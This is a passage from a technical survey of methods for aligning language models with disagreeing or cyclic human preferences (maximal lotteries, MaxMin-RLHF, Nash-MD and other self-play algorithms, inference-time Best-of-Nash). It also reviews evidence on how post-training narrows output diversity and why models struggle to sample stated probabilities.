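where U(x, y) is larger when more people prefer y to x. One natural choice is U(x, y) = (P(y ≻ x) − ½)/τ. After many steps, the probabilities settle at a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the starting response. Koriyama and Liang prove that the distance to this distribution shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, and that the factor is smaller when a single reward explains most of U.

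They also prove that MCHF and NLHF nearly agree when a single reward explains almost all of U. In a simulation with 20 responses, the two policies were almost identical. The first step of MCHF is then close to RLHF, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles.

The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but it doesn't represent groups proportionally, and Koriyama and Liang don't claim that it does. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, MCHF gives the three traffic responses 42.6%, 29.9% and 27.5% of the time, which is close to proportional only by coincidence. As τ falls towards zero, the chain almost always moves from y1 to y3 to y2 and back to y1, so the proportions approach an even split, whatever the sizes of the three groups.

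MCHF can also underrepresent a majority when cycles are strong. Suppose 55% of people rank d first and 45% rank it last, while three other responses form a symmetric cycle with majorities of two-thirds. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, NLHF and MCHF both give d about 26% of the time. At τ = 0.02, NLHF gives d 80% of the time and MCHF only 1.5%. The chain tends to move to the response with the largest majority over the current one. From any response in the cycle, that is the next response in the cycle, so the chain rarely reaches d.

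Its most useful feature for minorities may be that a dissatisfied user can ask for another response, which the model chooses based on the one they just rejected. In a symmetric cycle of three responses, a user who keeps drawing from the NLHF policy needs three attempts on average to get their favourite. If the model instead always moves to the response that most people prefer to the last one, the user needs two attempts on average.

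### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 for groups that a single reward serves badly. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method learns several reward functions, one for each group, and then trains a policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)]

The developer doesn't have to label the groups. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and refitting the groups' rewards. But the algorithm needs enough information about each person to tell the groups apart, and a single anonymous comparison from each person can't provide it.

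Maximising the minimum also requires comparing one group's rewards with another's. Because the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences in reward, developers have to choose a zero point for each group. That choice can change which group counts as worst off, and developers can't determine the right choice from the preference comparisons.

Strength of feeling matters just as much. The earlier discussion of distortion gave two sets of utilities that fit the traffic rankings equally well. If supporters of the charge care most, the policy that does best for the worst-off group gives 9% y1, 33% y2 and 58% y3. If opponents care most, it gives 82% y1 and 9% of each of the others. The second policy favours the charge because people who support the charge gain so little from any response that they become the worst-off group.

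Kim and colleagues mention several later approaches. Ramesh and colleagues also aim to protect the worst-off group, but without a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues analyse other ways of combining groups' rewards, including the sum, the product, and a rule that helps the worst-off group first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Park and colleagues combine people's preference models into a single policy or train personalised ones. Yao and colleagues estimate how beliefs are distributed within a group and condition responses on those beliefs. Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally need explicit group labels, which developers often lack. This objection applies less to MaxMin-RLHF, which estimates the groups itself.

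### Which aim is right?

The next table compares four policies for the traffic example, using the utilities from the case in which supporters of the charge care most.

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | Worst-case win rate | Lowest ratio to first choices | Utility of the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully optimised RLHF | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.060 |
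| Proportional rule | 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 1 | 0.085 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 9% | 33% | 58% | 37% | 0.20 | 0.124 |

Each of the last three policies does best by the standard it was designed for, so none is better overall at respecting disagreement. The maximal lottery protects against a majority preferring something else, the proportional rule gives each group influence in proportion to its size, and the last policy prevents any group from doing very badly.

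Proportionality is most attractive when opinion is almost evenly divided. Kim and colleagues point out that a tiny shift in opinion can then reverse the outcome under RLHF or NLHF, while a proportional policy would hardly change.

Proportionality is less attractive when people share a good second choice. Suppose three equal groups each have their own favourite response, and all rank a fourth response second. Two-thirds of people prefer the fourth response to each favourite, so a maximal lottery always gives it. If everyone likes the fourth response nearly as much as their favourite and gets nothing from the other two, it is also best for the worst-off group. Yet random dictatorship never gives it, because it is nobody's first choice. Kim and colleagues' rule gives it 40% of the time, but only because the comparisons can't rule out that some people rank it first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge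 that their definition of proportionality considers only first choices, and they hope to extend it.

Protecting the worst-off group has a drawback too, because it ignores the size of each group. Suppose 99% of people get a utility of one from response A and zero from response B, while the other 1% get the reverse. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives each response half the time. That may be reasonable if response A seriously harms the 1%, but it is hard to defend if they merely prefer a different style.

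## Do training algorithms reach the mixed policy?

Simple self-play does not settle on a maximal lottery when preferences are cyclic. Successive policies circle the lottery, and only their average approaches it. Newer algorithms come with proofs that the final policy reaches an equilibrium, but the proofs rely on assumptions that language models don't meet. Most experiments have measured win rates, which can't show whether a model learned the right probabilities.

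### Why self-play goes in circles

In self-play, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. The process then repeats with the updated policy. A response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, so rewards change as the policy changes.

The textbook form of this update is called multiplicative weights:

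π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

Here π_t is the policy at step t, η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the traffic example, suppose training starts from an even split. The charge (y1) wins 55% of the time against that policy, so it becomes more common. No change (y3) beats the charge, so its probability rises next, followed by that of cheaper buses (y2), and then the charge again. With very small steps, the policy follows a closed loop. The probability of y1 ranges from 24% to 76%, y2 from 1% to 34%, and y3 from 17% to 67%.

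The average policy over one lap is exactly the maximal lottery. Each response ends the lap with the probability it started with, so its win rate against the policy must average one half over the lap. Each response therefore ties with the average policy, and only the 50/10/40 mixture ties with every response.

Larger steps turn the loop into an outward spiral. Let π* be the maximal lottery and measure the distance from it by KL(π* ‖ π_t). One update changes this distance by

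log Σ π_t(y) · e^(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)) − η · (P(π* ≻ π_t) − ½)

The second term is zero here, because every policy ties with a lottery that uses all three responses. The first term can't be negative. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so the exponents average zero, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The distance therefore grows at every step unless the policy is already the lottery. For small η, the growth is proportional to η².

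The average policy still converges if the step size η is small enough. After T steps from an even split, any rival's win rate against the average policy is at most 1/2 + log(3)/(ηT) + η/8. With 10,000 steps and the best η, the average policy wins at least 49.2% of the time against any rival.

### What happens when a developer releases one checkpoint

Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its duality gap:

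DualGap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″)

The duality gap is twice the amount by which a policy's worst-case win rate falls short of one half, so it is zero only for a maximal lottery. Always recommending the charge has a duality gap of 0.10, as does an even split.

A single checkpoint from the loop can be worse than either. When y3 is most common, the policy recommends no change 67% of the time and wins only 39% of the time against a rival that always recommends cheaper buses. Its duality gap is 0.23. Stopping training there would leave the model easier to beat than it was at the start.

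The developer could release the average policy by storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each response, but this takes a lot of storage for large models. Averaging the checkpoints' network weights leaves only one model to store, but its output probabilities generally aren't the average of the checkpoints' probabilities. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) studies how to convert a guarantee for the average policy into one for the last policy.

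The theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The practical version runs repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses and keeps one checkpoint. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) reimplements the practical version and acknowledges that this version lacks the theoretical version's guarantees.

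The practical version also loses information about disagreement before training starts. An annotator model scores each response, and training uses only pairs with a large enough difference in score. One set of scores always produces a ranking, so the labels from each round can't contain a cycle for any prompt. Training on these labels doesn't push the model towards a mixture, so keeping only one checkpoint is a minor problem.

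### Nash-MD pulls the policy towards the reference

A KL penalty gives the game a single equilibrium and also counteracts the outward spiral. Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the penalty in two steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy. The blend gives each response a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Compute each response's win rate against the blend, then apply the multiplicative-weights update to the blend.

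If π*_τ is the penalised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The blending shrinks the policy's distance from the equilibrium by a fraction ητ, while the update adds at most 2η². When η is small, the shrinking outweighs the addition until the policy is very close to the equilibrium. If η falls over time as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last policy, so the developer needs only one checkpoint.

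The developer still has to choose τ. A lower τ brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the maximal lottery, but it takes more training steps to guarantee that the policy gets close to that equilibrium. The bound guarantees a KL distance of at most 0.01 after 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1, compared with 8 million at τ = 0.01. Real runs may converge faster.

Comparing responses with the blend instead of the current policy also gives Nash-MD a better convergence bound. Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, a similar method by Shani and colleagues, uses the current policy. MTPO's last policy also converges, but the speed depends on the smallest positive probability under the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model. The bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on that probability.

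### Moving the reference removes the bias

Instead of lowering τ, a developer can solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) and COMAL are based on this idea. Each stage's policy satisfies

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/τ) / Z

This looks like multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/τ, but the win rate is now against the new policy instead of the old one. That change reverses the spiral. The same calculation as before gives

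KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k)

so every stage that changes the policy brings it closer to the original, unpenalised equilibrium, whatever the value of τ.

In the traffic example with τ = 0.1, the policy moves as follows.

| Stage | y1 | y2 | y3 | KL distance from the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 51% | 24% | 25% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 61% | 14% | 25% | 0.05 |
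| 3 | 63% | 8% | 29% | 0.04 |

The policy still circles the lottery, overshooting on y1 before y3 catches up, but it now spirals inwards.

Each stage is a full training problem, though, and an approximate solution weakens the guarantee. Moving the reference also means that the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, which is one of the reasons for having a penalty. After many stages, the policy may be so far from the original model that the preference model is inaccurate.

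### Extragradient and optimistic updates look one step ahead

An algorithm can approximate the win rates against the new policy without solving a whole game. An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to update the policy it had before the step. An optimistic method saves computation by reusing the previous round's win rates for the trial step.

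Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy produced by optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without any bias from τ. After an initial period, its distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step (linear convergence).

The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The traffic example has one, but the colour example doesn't, because its maximal lottery always gives blue. The condition almost never holds for a language model, whose possible responses include nonsense that everyone rejects. It also usually fails when the number of responses is even, because a maximal lottery without ties typically uses an odd number of them.

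Even when the condition holds, convergence can be slow. In the proof, the bound on the initial period can grow with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games, even with two actions per player. The speed of linear convergence therefore depends on the game, and developers can't rely on any one speed for every prompt.

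The next table compares the guarantees. Except for Nash-MD's, the step counts come from Chen and colleagues' comparison and omit constants and logarithmic factors. SPPO is a self-play method, ONPO is an optimistic self-play method, and EGPO is an extragradient method.

| Method | What converges | Which equilibrium | Proven speed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average | Original | 1/δ² steps for a duality gap of δ | Small steps |
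| SPPO | Average | Original | 1/δ² steps | An inner training problem at each step |
| ONPO | Average | Original | 1/δ steps | An inner training problem at each step |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Penalised | KL distance at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Step size that falls over time |
| MPO | Last policy | Original | 1/δ² steps | An inner training problem at each step |
| EGPO | Last policy | Original, to within δ | 1/δ steps | One gradient update per step is enough |
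| OMWU | Last policy | Original | log(1/δ) steps after an initial period | An equilibrium that uses every response |

(Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear, but the theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rate of 1/T. With a fixed step size, the proof gives linear convergence only until the distance reaches about 2η/τ.)

### What the proofs leave out

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these analyses treat the preferences as fixed and known. In practice, a model learns about a response only by sampling it and having it compared with another. If the reference policy almost never produces the response that would beat the current policy, self-play may never reveal that the current policy can be beaten.

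Nan and colleagues prove that this can happen with INPO, a self-play method that updates the policy directly from pairs of responses. They construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs to bring its penalised duality gap below a constant grows like e^(1/(4τ)). This exponential is about 12 at τ = 0.1 but about 70 billion at τ = 0.01. A small τ reduces the bias, but in the worst case INPO then needs too many samples to find the important responses.

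Their own method, ENPO, also samples from an "explorer" policy, chosen to expose parts of the game that the data cover poorly. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. They report that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version outperformed the other methods they tested across several benchmarks. The theorem about INPO concerns a game built to be difficult, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs with ordinary prompts.

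The preference model's errors remain even if optimisation is perfect. Self-play may make them larger, because it moves the policy towards responses that the preference model overrates.

The proofs also assume that the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, but a neural network's parameters affect many responses at once. Raising the probability of one response that recommends the traffic charge will probably make similar texts more likely, and may also affect unrelated ones. Tsai and colleagues note that DNO's theory assumes that the model can represent each round's target policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

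### Computing the mixture at the time of the request

A developer can avoid training the policy altogether by computing a mixture over a short list of candidates. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose an algorithm called Best-of-Nash:

1. Draw N responses to the user's prompt from an existing model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair.
3. Solve the linear program for a maximal lottery over the N responses.
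4. Draw the answer from that lottery.

Comparing every pair of 64 candidates takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated optimistic updates and returns their average. This average is easy to store because it is just one probability per candidate, so there is no need to choose a checkpoint.

Candidates that repeat an idea in equivalent words do no harm, because exact copies don't change a maximal lottery. Missing ideas can do harm, though. Suppose the model recommends cheaper buses only 1% of the time but often gives the other two responses. There is a 53% chance that none of the 64 candidates recommends cheaper buses. The lottery then always picks no change, which beats the charge but loses badly to cheaper buses. Over many requests, the resulting policy wins only 37% of the time against a rival that always recommends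 cheaper buses.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the existing model, and C is one divided by the probability of that model's rarest response. If the three traffic responses are equally likely and ε is 0.03, the bound is 0.27, which guarantees a worst-case win rate of about 37%. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times εC.

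For individual texts, C is so large that the bound is uninformative. It could be informative only if the responses were grouped into a few distinct ideas. The bound still shows that a developer needs both an accurate preference model and an existing model that gives every important response reasonably often.

In their main experiment, Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 candidate responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the chosen responses against the datasets' reference answers.

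| Dataset | Existing model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, both methods roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO, even though they require no training. But each comparison was with one fixed answer, and choosing the single best candidate could have produced similar gains.

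### Do higher win rates show that a model found the mixture?

A policy can beat every opponent in an experiment and still lose to one that nobody tried. A better test would be to freeze the trained policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The opponent's success would give a lower bound on the duality gap, though failure might only mean that the opponent was trained badly.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 models on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. All the trained models started from the same reference policy. The table gives some of the win rates.

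| Model | Against the reference policy | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD, 12.5% weight on the reference policy in the blend | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Trained only to beat the reference policy | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The model in the last row shows the danger of training against a fixed opponent. It beat the reference policy 94% of the time but lost badly to models trained against stronger opponents. The best Nash-MD model beat all 13 others. This is encouraging, but the researchers caution that the experiment wasn't designed to show that one method is superior. RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model, so differences between the reward and preference models may explain some of the results.

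The experiment also compared the averaged policy with the last one, using a variant called Nash-EMA that keeps a moving average of the network's parameters. The average beat the last policy 66% of the time in one setting and 48% in the other. Averaging can therefore make a large difference in a real language model, but these figures don't show whether the policies were circling an equilibrium.

Tsai and colleagues ran practical DNO for three rounds on two small open models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. These were single runs from 2024, and GPT-4o supplied example responses, scored the training data and judged the results. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's example responses lowered the win rate by at least six points, while changing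 the number of the model's own samples from one to seven had much less effect. Much of the improvement may therefore come from imitating GPT-4o rather than from playing a game.

Gains on this benchmark don't distinguish game-theoretic training from reward-based training either. Tsai and colleagues cite scores of 42.6% for INPO and 44.7% for SimPO, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so the comparison isn't fair, but SimPO's score shows that a model can do well on the benchmark without learning cyclic preferences.

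Of these experiments, only the one in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares learned probabilities with a known lottery. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. In the earlier five-person example, RLHF put nearly all the probability on red, while self-play put nearly all of it on blue, the Condorcet winner. When the preferences of three equal groups of voters formed a symmetric cycle, self-play gave each colour a probability of about a third, while the model trained with RLHF always answered green.

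This is evidence that a language model can learn a maximal lottery, but the conditions were favourable. There were only three possible answers, and the payoffs came directly from the recorded votes instead of a learned preference model. The researchers also made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colours and added an entropy bonus. The algorithm they describe returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

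An even split was also the easiest mixture to find. In a symmetric cycle, an entropy bonus over the three colours pulls the policy towards the correct even split, so it helps convergence without adding bias. In the traffic example, the same bonus would pull the policy away from the correct 50/10/40 mixture. An uneven target like that would be a much better test of whether the model learned its probabilities from people's preferences.

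## Do trained language models randomise in practice?

Trained language models vary their wording, but their answers to a prompt often share one main idea. Models told to choose between options with particular probabilities tend to pick one option far too often. Preference training causes only part of this narrowing. Several methods restore some variety, but they aren't designed to produce the probabilities that make a mixture hard to beat.

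### How much variety does training remove?

To measure how varied a model's responses are, researchers usually sample many responses to a prompt and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. More similar embeddings indicate less varied responses.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied the responses were from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. It sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the variety of the base model (the model before any post-training).

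| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model reasons before it answers, and it learned from examples written by only two other models. The Instruct model answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero model skips the first two stages.

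DPO, the only stage that trains on preferences, removed less variety than instruction tuning in both cases. Think had little variety left before DPO, so its four-point drop doesn't show that DPO is harmless. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs used for Instruct, so its figure isn't a clean measure of the effect of human preferences.

By another measure, 16 responses contained the equivalent of 3.4 different answers before training and 1.8 after. The range of vocabulary stayed about the same or grew, so a developer who checked only the wording would have missed the drop.

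Some of this loss is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. In creative writing, variety fell by 63%, but a model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

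Disputed questions don't have correct answers, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its responses still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. They acknowledge that their measures don't show which perspectives a model has lost.

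Kirk and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that RLHF made responses to the same prompt less varied. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3 8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the trained version, which scored 5.95 times as high for quality. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should resemble, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

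### Do different models give the same answers?

If all models favour the same answer, users can't find a less common one by switching models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how similar models' responses are, using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They sampled 50 responses per request from each of 25 models. On a scale where one means identical, the average similarity between a model's own responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

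These figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

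Counting how many responses use the same idea gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. In responses from 43 of the models in the original study, the share was 90.2%. However, responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study measured how much people's own answers vary. The river metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" responses.

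### Where does the narrowing come from?

Much of this similarity between responses is already present in the reference policy. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open family of models, on the same 100 requests. Responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. The set of requests with the most uniform answers also changed little from one stage to the next.

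When the base model Llama 3.1 8B was given a plain sentence about time and left to complete it, it produced comparisons as different as a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same sentence, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. The base model can therefore produce varied answers, but adding text that sounds like an assistant is enough to make most of them the same.

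Convergence depends on the training examples as well as the base model. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, but their own results suggest that this is too strong. In a set of about a thousand training examples, one copy of a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, but five to seven copies were enough for the model to adopt an implausible comparison. Karouzos and colleagues found that further tuning on more varied sources restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost.

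Preference labels can narrow the answers further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes evidence that annotators favour text that base models find likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is called typicality bias. To see its effect, suppose it adds α · log π_ref(y) to the reward of each response. The optimal RLHF policy is then proportional to

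π_ref(y)^(1 + α/τ) · e^(r(y)/τ)

If α equals τ, training squares the reference probabilities and renormalises them. Three equally good responses with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because a reward model that perfectly fits these choices reproduces the bias. Whether it is a bias is debatable, since some people may simply like familiar answers.

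As explained earlier, reward maximisation magnifies small differences in reward, including those caused by the reward model's errors. Jiang and colleagues took 50 requests with 15 responses each, had 25 people rate each response, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Part of this drop is statistical, because any imperfect score correlates less well with ratings that are close together.

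### Why a higher temperature doesn't produce the right mixture

Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results so they add up to one. Temperatures above one flatten the probabilities, but they can't change which token is most likely.

Suppose a single token determines which traffic response the model gives. An RLHF policy with a uniform reference policy and KL weight τ gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), and sampling at temperature T makes this proportional to e^(r/(τT)). Raising the temperature therefore has the same effect as training with a larger KL weight, so the earlier results for KL weights apply here. No temperature raises the worst-case win rate above 48%, and none makes "no change" more common than "cheaper buses", although it is more common in the maximal lottery.

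A developer who had trained a model to give the correct 50/10/40 mixture could also distort it at this stage. At T = 2 the model would give the three responses 43%, 19% and 38% of the time, and at T = 0 it would always recommend the charge.

In longer answers, flattening also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At T = 2, the chance of a nonsensical token rises to 50% at every step. Developers therefore often combine temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens, but the rule can also discard the start of a sensible answer that is unusual.

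Jiang and colleagues tried one of these rules, min-p, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. At a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human evaluations by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail too.

### Can models follow stated probabilities?

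Putting the desired probabilities in the prompt has worked poorly in tests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked 200 times to flip a coin answered heads 85% of the time.

Telling a model which probabilities to use can make its choices less random. For a choice that should split 70–30, the gap between the model's top two logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) was 6.5 without the instruction and 14.75 with it. A gap of 14.75 means odds of about 2.5 million to one, when they should be 7 to 3. At a temperature of 2, the highest the model's interface allowed, the odds would still be about 1,600 to one. For a choice between five options with a target of 40/30/15/10/5, the temperature would have to be at least 56, according to the paper. This may be because training rewards correct answers, so the model treats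 the most probable option as the correct one.

Models have a similar problem when choosing random numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned version was further from uniform. Among the tuned versions, the most common choice from 1 to 5 was 3 in 30 of 33 tests, and from 1 to 10 it was 7 in 28 of 33. These preferences can't come from small samples, because the paper measures the models' full probability distributions.

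*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than aligned models at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. The opponent could query the model beforehand and then choose the best reply. Any predictable player loses to such an opponent, just as a pure policy loses to some rival when preferences are cyclic.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates choosing a mixture from carrying it out. It uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The prizes for the two sides can be unequal. At equilibrium, a player's mixture depends only on the opponent's prizes, because it must leave the opponent with nothing to gain by favouring one side. Similarly, in the traffic lottery, the margin between two responses determines the probability of the third.

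The models played nearly pure strategies and responded to their own prizes, which they should ignore in equilibrium. Human players in Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiment also responded to their own prizes. When the researchers stated the probabilities, the models usually chose the more likely side. Reasoning before answering didn't fix this. Showing models their past choices led them to alternate or fill quotas, which an opponent can predict.

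With an external randomising tool, every model followed stated probabilities closely. But when models had to choose the probabilities themselves, some stopped using the tool as their own prize grew. A system like Best-of-Nash doesn't rely on the language model to choose the probabilities or to randomise, because it computes a lottery from a preference model and draws the answer with ordinary software.

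### How far do prompts help?

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, and draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a way to get around typicality bias without training. Much of its benefit may come from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), researchers asked models for up to 1,000 answers to simple questions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 97.8% of the possible answers when it also stated probabilities, and 96.5% when it only listed answers. For GPT-4o, stating probabilities lowered coverage from 94.1% to 92.2%.

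Other methods aim to make the draw itself more accurate. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string before it chooses, so that the choice can depend on the string. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adapts rejection sampling, in which a simple procedure proposes an answer and the model accepts or rejects it. For the 50/10/40 traffic mixture, the procedure could propose the three responses equally often, and the model would accept the charge every time, cheaper buses 20% of the time and no change 80% of the time. The model must still make the last two decisions at random, so this method still needs a reliable source of randomness. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from the distributions they state.

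Rewording a request can also make responses more varied, though less than similarity scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for originality in different ways, and all five increased the variety of the embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase wasn't statistically significant, and more of the responses were too unclear to classify.

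### Can training preserve variety?

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even when several answers are equally good. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that learned to find paths through a network. They proved that if correct paths get a reward of one and incorrect paths get zero, policy-gradient training without a KL penalty is the same as training the model to imitate the correct paths it has just sampled. This means that once all its paths are correct, the model is only trained to imitate its own output.

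Suppose two paths are both correct and equally likely. A batch of samples will often contain more of one than the other, and the update will make that path more likely. These changes to the log-odds cancel on average, but nothing pulls the model back towards an even split, so it gradually drifts away at random. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, variety kept falling after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems.

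This last result depends on how the algorithm uses rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of samples, so a group in which every answer is correct causes no update. The theory is also consistent with RL-Zero keeping 93% of its variety without a KL penalty, because those models were far from perfect accuracy. They solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage for Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety.

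Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserves variety but can reduce accuracy. They suggest Q-learning, which estimates the value of each next step instead of reinforcing the steps the model happened to sample. Equally good steps get equal values, so the model can keep using all of them. This worked in their small network and in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, as long as they also rewarded intermediate steps. For disputed questions, Q-learning would preserve variety only among answers with the same reward, and people's preferences wouldn't determine how often the model gave each answer.

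Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, make variety the objective. Their method, QEMPO, looks for the policy with the highest entropy whose average reward is at least that of the RLHF policy:

maximise H(π), subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

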